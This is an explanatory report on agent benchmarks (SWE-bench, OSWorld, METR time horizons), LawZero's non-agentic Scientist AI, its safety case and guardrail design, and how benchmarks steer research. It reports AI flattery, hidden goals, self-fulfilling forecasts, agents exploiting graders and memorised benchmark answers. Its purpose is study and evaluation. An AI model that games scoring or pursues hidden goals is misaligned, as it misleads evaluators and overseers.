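# Agent benchmarks and the direction of AI research

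## Benchmarks, agents, non-agentic designs and the argument that links them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks might be several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, or several hundred bugs in real software, each with tests that show whether a fix worked. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their benchmark scores. When developers release a model, they usually show a few scores near the top of the announcement. These scores are the headline report, and a long technical document supports them.

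For years the typical benchmark for language models was a set of questions with gradable answers. Several of the best-known benchmarks are now agent benchmarks, which score the outcome of many actions that a system takes in an environment without a person directing each step. SWE-bench tests whether a system can repair software projects, and OSWorld tests whether it can operate a desktop computer. The evaluator METR reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the system has a given chance (usually 50%) of completing.

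A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or click a button. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model tools and runs the actions it chooses. In a bug-fixing task, the harness sends the model the bug report and a list of permitted commands. The model outputs a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model outputs a final patch or the budget runs out. A score on an agent benchmark therefore measures the model and the harness together.

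Some researchers want non-agentic forms of advanced AI, built to predict, estimate or explain, with no goals of their own about how the world turns out. A weather model, for example, can forecast an 80% chance of rain without any preference about whether it rains. These researchers worry that competition on agent benchmarks makes progress on non-agentic designs less visible, so the designs attract less investment than they deserve.

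### Three things "agentic" can describe

People apply the word "agentic" to tasks, harnesses and models, and one can be agentic when the others are not. A task is agentic when success normally takes a series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A harness is agentic when the model's output determines what happens next, such as which file to open, which search to run or when to stop. A model is agentic when the trained network itself has goals, in the sense that its outputs tend toward some outcomes over others.

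Agency in the model is the hardest of these to observe, and it depends on training. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) describes two stages. Pretraining teaches a network to imitate text written by people with goals. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, then strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, including acting successfully through software tools. On this account, a current commercial model already has some agency before anyone puts it in a harness. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a model trained only on the statistics of human text can work in a goal-directed way, if the harness writes a goal into each input and treats the output as what a person with that goal would do.

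Four cases show how the labels combine.

| Case | Agentic task? | Agentic harness? | Agentic model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers one question | No | No | Usually, to a degree |
| A fixed pipeline writes a software patch | Yes | No | Depends on the model inside |
| A forecaster searches the web | No | Yes, if the model picks the searches | Depends on the model inside |
| A person acts on a predictor's output | No | No | No, if training ignored the effects of predictions |

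The chatbot takes no actions beyond its answer, but this is little evidence about the model itself. Bengio gives the everyday example of flattery, in which training on human approval shifts answers toward what the user wants to hear.

A programmer fixed the pipeline's steps in advance: find the most likely file, request ten candidate repairs, run the tests, and submit the best candidate. The model never chooses the next step. But if the benchmark grades only the final patch, the pipeline can compete with full agents on equal terms. Calling a task agentic is therefore a claim about how systems usually succeed at it, and someone may find a way that doesn't need an agent. Conversely, the forecaster is scored on a single probability, but may have spent an hour directing its own search to reach it.

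The predictor with a human reader is the hard case because its output does change the world. A published election forecast, for example, can shift the election. But the person holds the goal and takes the action. Two changes would undo this. First, if training rewarded the predictor when its published forecasts came true, it could raise its score by making self-fulfilling forecasts. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training instead on hypothetical questions of the form "if you answered 30%, how likely would the event be?", but they call accurate evaluation of such questions an open problem. Second, if a program replaced the person, repeatedly asked what an agent would do to reach some goal, and carried out the answers, the whole system would be an agent even though the predictor itself was unchanged. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues list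 this as a way that users could turn the proposed design into an agent, on purpose or by accident.

### LawZero's Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is the main worked-out proposal for a non-agentic design. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. LawZero had US$30 million at its launch (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025). In September 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million) (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

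The proposal divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send email and run code. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has such a preference, while a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities does not. Giving one class double weight would make the same classifier goal-directed. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and colleagues claim that the dangers they describe require all three pillars, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The Scientist AI keeps intelligence, removes goal-directedness and limits affordances to outputting a probability. By their account, either change should be enough, and they make both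 for redundancy.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version. The core of this version is a Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the statement's Bayesian posterior probability, found by conditioning a prior over possible states of the world on a fixed dataset.

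The dataset needs special preparation, which LawZero calls contextualization. "The Earth is flat" enters the data as a record that a certain source wrote those words on a certain date, which is true whether or not the Earth is flat. Whether the Earth is flat becomes an unobserved variable, and training pushes the Predictor toward the probability that best explains who wrote what. A thousand more such posts would mainly give the system information about the people who post them. A second component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that bear on a question, like the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. If a question requires a database search, separate code runs it under explicit, audited criteria, and the Predictor receives the results only as further information.

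The 2025 proposal lists three uses: a tool to speed up scientific research, a guardrail that checks the actions of less trustworthy agents and blocks harmful ones, and a research aid for safely building even more capable AI. The guardrail comes first because it needs only a prediction of how likely an action is to cause harm. Bengio has since added an agent to the plan. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, he conceded that the world is demanding agents and proposed making one by using the Predictor to identify actions that would achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. "Non-agentic" therefore accurately describes the Predictor, but not everything LawZero hopes to build with it.

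Most of this is still design work. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that much remained to be done, and the July safety case gives requirements for contextualization but not a finished algorithm. Also in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale.

### The July 2026 safety case

The safety case addresses one danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals. Its main safeguard is consequence invariance, the rule that training may never reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its deployed answers cause. The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

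Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that drifts left or right at random and is affected by published predictions about it. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer the number toward a target on the right from every starting point, because any pull on one side must have a mirror image on the other. It can steer the number toward zero, however, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection is limited by the symmetries available, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyze how strong it is.

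At deployment a guardrail adds a second layer. For each answer, the Predictor estimates how far releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with staying silent, and the system withholds the answer if the rise reaches a set threshold. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its whole run of guarded answers would still raise the log-odds of harm beyond a tolerated level. The central theorem is short:

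probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000.

If C exists, the theorem is simple algebra, as the paper acknowledges, so the argument depends on C and R being small. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. That figure is so small mainly because the errors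 are assumed to be independent, and one systematic misunderstanding of harm could produce all of them together. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper allows that its sparsity estimate could fail if harmful errors lie along directions that the training objective barely penalizes. Nobody can currently compute C or R directly, though a search that found many dangerous Predictors would refute a claim that R is small.

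The case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. It also does not show that the Predictor would perform as well as its rivals. In the paper, that depends on separate premises that still need empirical tests, although LawZero wrote in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

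A common objection is that a strong enough predictor may fail in the same way agents do, because a goal-seeking process could form inside the network and bias the answers that matter most. LawZero replies that such a process would need a sustained pattern of errors. Training never rewards these errors, the objective penalizes them, and they should often show up in the Explainer's stated reasons. It concedes that this last check might miss beliefs the system cannot put into words.

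### The argument in five premises

The case against agent benchmarks, as it applies to designs like this one, runs as follows.

1. Visible benchmarks direct money, talent and training effort.
2. The most visible benchmarks now reward autonomous multi-step action.
3. Non-agentic designs cannot enter those benchmarks, or score poorly on them.
4. That shortfall reflects what the benchmarks measure, not lower usefulness or demand.
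5. Other benchmarks would redirect effort toward non-agentic designs.

The first three premises imply that non-agentic work gets less effort than it would under different tests. Someone could accept all three and see nothing wrong with this result, so the argument needs premise 4. Premise 5 adds the remedy.

Premise 1 is about steering, which is a benchmark's causal effect on what researchers and laboratories work on. Leaderboard attention and spending rising together would not establish this effect, because a laboratory that already plans to sell coding agents has a reason to promote coding benchmarks. Better evidence would be that work on a problem increased after someone outside the laboratories released a benchmark for it, while work on a similar problem without a benchmark did not. Developers' accounts of why they chose a project would also help.

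Testing premise 2 requires counting benchmarks. One would collect headline reports from several developers over several years, set a rule for "most visible" before counting, and then sort each benchmark by the definition above.

Premise 3 contains two claims, one about whether a non-agentic system can enter a benchmark and one about whether it would score poorly. Submission rules and task formats show whether it can enter. Testing whether it would score poorly requires experiments that vary one thing at a time. The first would compare the same model in a fixed pipeline and in an agentic harness. The second would compare models with and without goal-directed training in the same harness, using stand-ins for a Scientist AI until someone finishes building one.

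Evidence for premise 4 has to come from outside the disputed benchmarks, such as what customers pay for or how much harm a guardrail prevents. Usefulness may also differ from demand, since a guardrail can protect people who never buy it. The obvious rival explanation for laboratories' focus on agents is that buyers want them, and Bengio's own remarks support it. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying at Davos in 2025 that agents are where companies "can make the fast buck." Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, said that the world's demand for agents was until recently the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI. If laboratories would have built agents just as eagerly without leaderboards, the benchmarks did not cause that focus.

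Premise 5 needs a precedent, ideally a benchmark that drew research effort toward something no laboratory was already selling. Hemmadi reported in August 2025 that a Gates Foundation grant would help LawZero develop new benchmarks as well as algorithms, so at least one funder has backed the attempt. The new benchmark would also have to favor non-agentic designs, not only the kind of output they produce. A forecasting leaderboard scores probabilities, which an agent can also produce after an hour of searching the web. If such agents took the top places, the leaderboard could draw effort into prediction without encouraging work on non-agentic designs.

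## How SWE-bench, OSWorld and time horizons score autonomous action

Whether a non-agentic design can do well on an agent benchmark depends on what the grader checks. On SWE-bench, the grader runs software tests on a patch. On OSWorld, it inspects a computer after the AI system has stopped using it. METR converts more than a thousand passes and failures per model into a length of time.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

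Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, released SWE-bench in October 2023. They collected 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a real bug report or feature request, called an issue, with the change the project's maintainers made to resolve it. The system under test receives the issue and the code from before that change, and must return a patch, a list of lines to add and delete.

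Suppose a user of a calendar library reports that adding one year to February 29 crashes the program, and the maintainers fix the crash and add two tests for leap days in the same change. The benchmark's builders restore the project to its state just before the fix and hold back the new tests. An agent might then search for the function that adds years, run it on February 29 to reproduce the crash, edit the function, and run the tests it can see. When the agent stops, the harness extracts its patch.

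The grader applies the patch to a clean copy of the project and runs two groups of tests. The first group, here the two leap-day tests, failed before the maintainers' change and passed after it. The second group passed both before and after, and catches patches that break something else. If the second group has 40 tests, the patch must pass all 42 or it scores zero.

In this example, the user never said what date the function should return. If the maintainers chose February 28 and the agent chose March 1, the agent fails, although both answers are defensible. The hidden tests come from one reference solution, so they can encode choices that the issue left open. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Position*.

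The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The researchers retrieved some relevant files for it, and it wrote a patch in a single attempt rather than acting as an agent. Agents later dominated the leaderboard, although some simple fixed pipelines also did well.

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Model developers soon adopted it as a standard headline score. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on it for two reasons. It had re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not reliably solve and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). It also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce reference patches or task details from memory, so the models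 had probably seen them in training.

Scores still kept rising, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. A patch can pass a flawed test if it happens to match the maintainers' choices, so 84% was never a strict ceiling. But some of the gain above 84% may come from memorized reference patches or from skill at predicting what maintainers would do.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages, and the typical fix is longer. Some of the code belongs to private companies, so models are less likely to have trained on it. The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the public tasks, and Anthropic reported 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. The other successors that Gorinova and colleagues list include SWE-rebench, which has more than 32,000 automatically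 generated tasks but no human checking, and Terminal-Bench, which tests general command-line work, not just bug-fixing.

Graders also accept bad patches, as several audits collected by Gorinova and colleagues show. Aleithan and colleagues found that the issue text contained the solution for about a third of the successful patches they examined, and that nearly another third had passed only weak tests. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of patches counted as successful failed tests written by the projects' own developers, and that 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch. The 29.6% figure is harder to interpret, because a patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct.

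Evidence from outside the benchmark supports this. Li and colleagues followed 456,000 code changes that agents proposed to 61,000 real projects, and maintainers accepted between 35% and 64% of them, depending on the agent. Headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70% at the time. The gap is only suggestive because the tasks differ. Maintainers also reject working code for many reasons, including duplicated functions and poor fit with the rest of the project, which hidden tests cannot detect.

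### OSWorld and the final state of a desktop

Tianbao Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in April 2024. It has 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset to the same starting point for every attempt. The tasks involve a web browser, office programs, an email client, an image editor and the file system. About a quarter of them require several programs.

The harness runs the same kind of loop as in bug-fixing, except that the model receives a screenshot, a text description of the screen, or both. The model replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing a line of text.

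When the system stops, a script written for the task inspects the machine. In one task, the system must delete whatever tracking data Amazon has saved in the browser, and the script checks the browser's cookie file for Amazon entries. The score is the same whether the system used the settings menu or wiped the file from a terminal, even if it spent ten minutes opening the wrong windows first. For a spreadsheet task, the script compares the saved file with a correct version.

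Computer science students who did not know the programs well completed 72.36% of OSWorld's tasks, while the best model at launch completed 12.24%. In July 2025 the maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, after working through about 300 reported problems. On that version, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview a month later. Both scores are higher than the students', but the students worked on the unrepaired tasks.

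The research institute Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld in 2025 and estimated that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors. It also found that about 15% needed only a terminal, and that in a further 30% a script could replace much of the clicking. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of skill with graphical programs than the benchmark's description suggests, though it is still evidence of autonomous action.

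### METR's time horizon

SWE-bench and OSWorld report the percentage of tasks solved, which is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks are. METR instead reports a time horizon, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure.

METR hires skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where no reliable human time exists, it uses an expert's estimate. It then runs a model in a harness several times on each task, with limits on time and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and records each run as a pass or a failure.

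The last step is to fit a curve. In the formula that METR gives in a research note on its modeling assumptions, the predicted odds of success on a task are

odds = (h / t)^β

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Tasks in large families of similar tasks get less weight, so that one family cannot dominate the result.

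Suppose the best fit for some model is h = 2 hours and β = 1. Its predictions are then as follows.

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The curve crosses 50% at two hours, which is the headline time horizon. The same fit gives an 80% time horizon of 30 minutes. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to seven and a half minutes. Two models with the same headline horizon can therefore differ a great deal in how reliable they are.

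A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, even if its horizon is two hours. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

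### Long horizons and too few long tasks

METR's task suite grew from 170 tasks in March 2025 to 228 in Time Horizon 1.1, released in early 2026. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

The new suite changed both individual scores and the trend. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. In the original data, the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

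Models soon exceeded what this suite could reliably measure, too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but advises against taking the specific number literally. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

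METR's research note shows that horizon estimates can change in unexpected ways near the upper end of the task suite. When every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes was changed to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower and push the 50% point further out. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. In another check, dropping the publicly available tasks cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine learning tasks on which it did very well.

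METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure." The update includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that the frontier horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

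Models did worse on tasks where nobody can check success quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

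The second test is unusual for METR because its output is a judgment, with no environment to change. A system built to estimate and explain could take it directly. Current models still do worse than people on it, so such a test can also measure improvement.

### What the re-analyses support

Statisticians and independent analysts reanalyzed METR's public data in October and November 2026. Their results were mostly consistent with the exponential trend but cast doubt on the individual numbers.

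Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Their method also predicted held-out results better than the baseline. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

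The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks lack valid measurements and rely on an expert's estimate instead. METR's research note estimates that four out of five of these are within a factor of four of the true time. Such noise tends to inflate the time horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for it might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

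METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people tried and gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the human times by the same factor changes every model's horizon equally and leaves the growth rate the same. The growth rate would be affected if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, since the long tasks would then look too short, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

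*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, a question that matters particularly for autonomy. Zhao shows that the slow decline in success on long tasks cannot support earlier analysts' conclusion that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the early part of a task.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Across all tasks, success is 50% at one hour, 41% at two hours and 36.5% at three. The risk of failure is constant within each task, but the overall risk appears to fall, from 50% of runs in the first hour to 18% of the remaining runs in the second, because most runs on hard tasks have already failed.

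Repeating each task helps to separate the two explanations. In this example, the chance that two separate runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 41%, the same as the success rate on two-hour tasks. The two rates are equal whenever the risk is constant within tasks. If both runs succeed more often than a single run of a task twice as long, the risk is rising as tasks go on. Pairs of runs did succeed more often for the five frontier models in METR's original data, which under Zhao's assumptions is evidence against a constant or falling risk. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also allows that the pattern could arise because human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. Settling this would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

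The strongest criticism concerns whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September 2026, Naam compares a horizon of 26.7 hours with company figures that work out to roughly 12 and 9 minutes.

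The long horizons in this comparison are extrapolated from a different index of AI capability, so the gap does not directly show an error in METR's own measurements. Some of the gap is also unsurprising, since METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do substantially worse when people grade the whole result. Even if the true ratio were a third of Naam's, a time horizon would be a poor guide to how much work a company can hand over to agents.

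### What the graders leave out

All three benchmarks give full credit for the right end state and none for most other things a useful system might provide. SWE-bench doesn't penalize wrong patches, so an agent that submits a patch with a 5% chance of working has an expected score of 0.05, while one that submits nothing scores zero. Agents therefore maximize their expected score by always submitting a patch, however doubtful. Disclosing that the patch is only 5% likely to work doesn't affect the score.

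Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks a model can do, and less of it is about chance variation between runs. A system that could tell in advance which tasks it can do would save people a lot of checking, but this ability would not change its time horizon.

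Explanations also earn no credit without a passing patch. In the leap-day example, an agent would score zero even if it correctly identified the faulty function, explained the crash, and listed both reasonable dates for the maintainers to choose from.

There are partial exceptions. About 30 of OSWorld's tasks are impossible by design, such as a request for a feature the program lacks, and the system gets credit for reporting that it cannot do them. METR's reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring and rescore them, so how a system got its result matters at least when it cheated.

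Grading by end state can reward an agent for doing nothing. In 2025, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of tests for whether a benchmark's tasks and grading are sound, and applied it to τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some customers in its airline tasks ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct end state is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, because the grader gave a failure to respond the same score as a justified refusal. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in task design or grading could distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

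The main obstacle for LawZero's Predictor is the form of the answer. SWE-bench requires a patch, but the Predictor gives the probability that a patch is correct. A fixed pipeline could still use it to choose among candidate patches. This is harder on OSWorld, because each click changes the screen and something has to choose the next one.

### One score for the model, harness and environment

Gorinova and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks also obscure which part of a system produced the score. Their main evidence comes from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where nine teams entered the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, in different harnesses. The scores ranged from 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode, and successive generations of a model often differ by no more than that.

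The comparison is not controlled, because the teams may have allowed different amounts of computing per task, and a team that tunes its harness on a public benchmark can raise its score there without making the harness better elsewhere. METR has a cleaner comparison, because it ran the same models on the same tasks when it moved to new evaluation software. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but the confidence intervals were wide. Of the five models, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference in task scores. The harness can clearly affect scores, but a 20-point spread is probably near the upper end of its effect when nobody is tuning for the leaderboard.

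Gorinova and colleagues work at Tessl, a company in the coding-agent business, and have built their own harness, so they stand to benefit if harnesses get more attention. Still, their proposals are modest. They want leaderboards to require entries to report the exact versions of the model, harness and environment, and to include at least one run that changes something other than the model. They also want benchmarks to evaluate the parts of a system separately, including those that check an agent's work.

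That last proposal would help non-agentic designs most. A predictor that spots bad patches, or a guardrail that blocks harmful commands, could work inside an agent that someone else built. If either raised the agent's score by five points, current leaderboards would normally attribute the gain to the whole system or the model that wrote the code. Preventing damage that the hidden tests don't detect would not change the score.

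## How benchmarks change what researchers and laboratories work on

Testing premise 1, that visible benchmarks steer research, requires comparing the work people do when a benchmark exists with the work they would have done without it. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on coding agents before a benchmark appears and 400 a year afterward. If cheaper computing and customer demand would have raised the number to 350 anyway, the benchmark accounts for only 50 of the 300 additional papers.

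Nobody can observe how much research a problem would have attracted without its benchmark. Similar problems without a benchmark are often poor comparisons, because people tend to build benchmarks for problems that are already attracting interest. A field's growth can also cause benchmarks to spread. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled benchmarks spreading in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as their field expanded. Some thought benchmarks caught on because the field had become too big to coordinate through personal contacts.

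A benchmark can change how much people work on a problem and which methods they use. The argument about non-agentic designs depends on both effects, but most of the historical evidence is about methods.

### Four channels of influence

Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that state-of-the-art benchmark results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the major machine learning venues. They argue that the safest career choice is then to make small improvements to the current best method. A student who spends two years on a method that starts ten points behind the best one on a benchmark may have nothing to publish.

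Funding provides the clearest example of a benchmark changing what researchers work on. In 1985 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had only a small budget for speech recognition, a field with a poor reputation. Allen Sears, a program manager, proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard. All teams would have to share their methods, and the most accurate would get the grant, so researchers had reason to pursue higher scores. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. A year later, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won decisively.

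But DARPA controlled both the test and the money, and no outside body does now. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Companies with their own money can ignore a benchmark they dislike. Press attention gives outsiders some influence, since it can make one result count for much more than another. In Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), Matthew Zeiler, a winner of the 2013 ImageNet image-recognition contest, recalls that promising speech recognition results shortly before the 2012 contest had not taken off publicly the way that year's ImageNet result did.

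Benchmarks also influence developers through a third channel, buyers. Companies often consult public rankings when they choose a language model, according to *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026). A developer that expects this has a reason to raise its score even if its engineers distrust the ranking. This effect is hard to separate from ordinary commercial demand, because a customer who wants a coding agent would probably ask for evidence of coding ability even if SWE-bench didn't exist.

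Benchmarks influence laboratories' work most directly through training. Like an agent benchmark, a reinforcement learning environment has a task, a workspace and an automatic grader. The model attempts the task many times, and the developer uses the grader's results to adjust it. In December 2024, Jiayi Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 bug-fixing tasks in the style of SWE-bench, each with its own tests. Training on it raised agents' scores on SWE-bench by up to 19 percentage points. Laboratories also buy environments from outside companies. In September 2025, TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

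A laboratory can train on environments like these without training on the benchmark itself or intending to game it. The benchmark still influences which skills the model is trained on, because it provides a ready-made format and a public measure of whether the training worked. Companies that sell coding agents would want some such environments anyway, so the amount spent on them doesn't measure the benchmark's influence.

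### How chess and ImageNet changed the choice of methods

The oldest well-studied case is chess. *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2011), by the historian Nathan Ensmenger, examines how the choice of chess as a standard problem shaped AI research in the 1970s. Some early researchers had hoped that chess programs would show how people think, but tournaments rewarded only winning, and the winning programs relied on tree search. They examined possible moves, the replies to those moves, and so on, then chose the move that left them best off against strong play. Faster computers could search deeper, so the programs kept improving without anyone learning much more about human players. Ensmenger's history gives a plausible mechanism and the right order of events, but there is no way to observe how the field would have developed if it had picked a different problem.

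Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and searched 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 for keywords related to five approaches to AI. The number of papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to rise sharply in 2013, the year after a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. The number of papers on rival methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian models, stayed roughly flat.

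A method's share of a growing field can fall even if nobody abandons it. If the field grows from 5,000 to 20,000 papers a year while the method stays at 500, its share drops from 10% to 2.5% because newcomers chose other methods. This kind of loss matters for non-agentic designs too, since the concern is where new money and people go.

The timing suggests that benchmarks were only part of the cause. DARPA's contests began in 1987, and for the next 25 years several families of methods competed on benchmarks and moved in and out of favor. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety partly to scarce data and computing, which kept the methods close in accuracy, and partly to reviewers and theorists who valued things other than accuracy. Around 2012, graphics chips and very large datasets became usable for training, and neural networks benefited from them far more than other methods did. *The Social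 Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes what followed as a symbiosis. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and because the networks were hard to interpret, it became harder to judge research in any other way.

Koch and Peterson also describe a smaller change, which shows how a reporting format can favor one method over another. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples. These plots showed when a method learned quickly from little data, even if another method was more accurate in the end. Tables that report only final accuracy have largely replaced these curves, so readers usually can't see this advantage.

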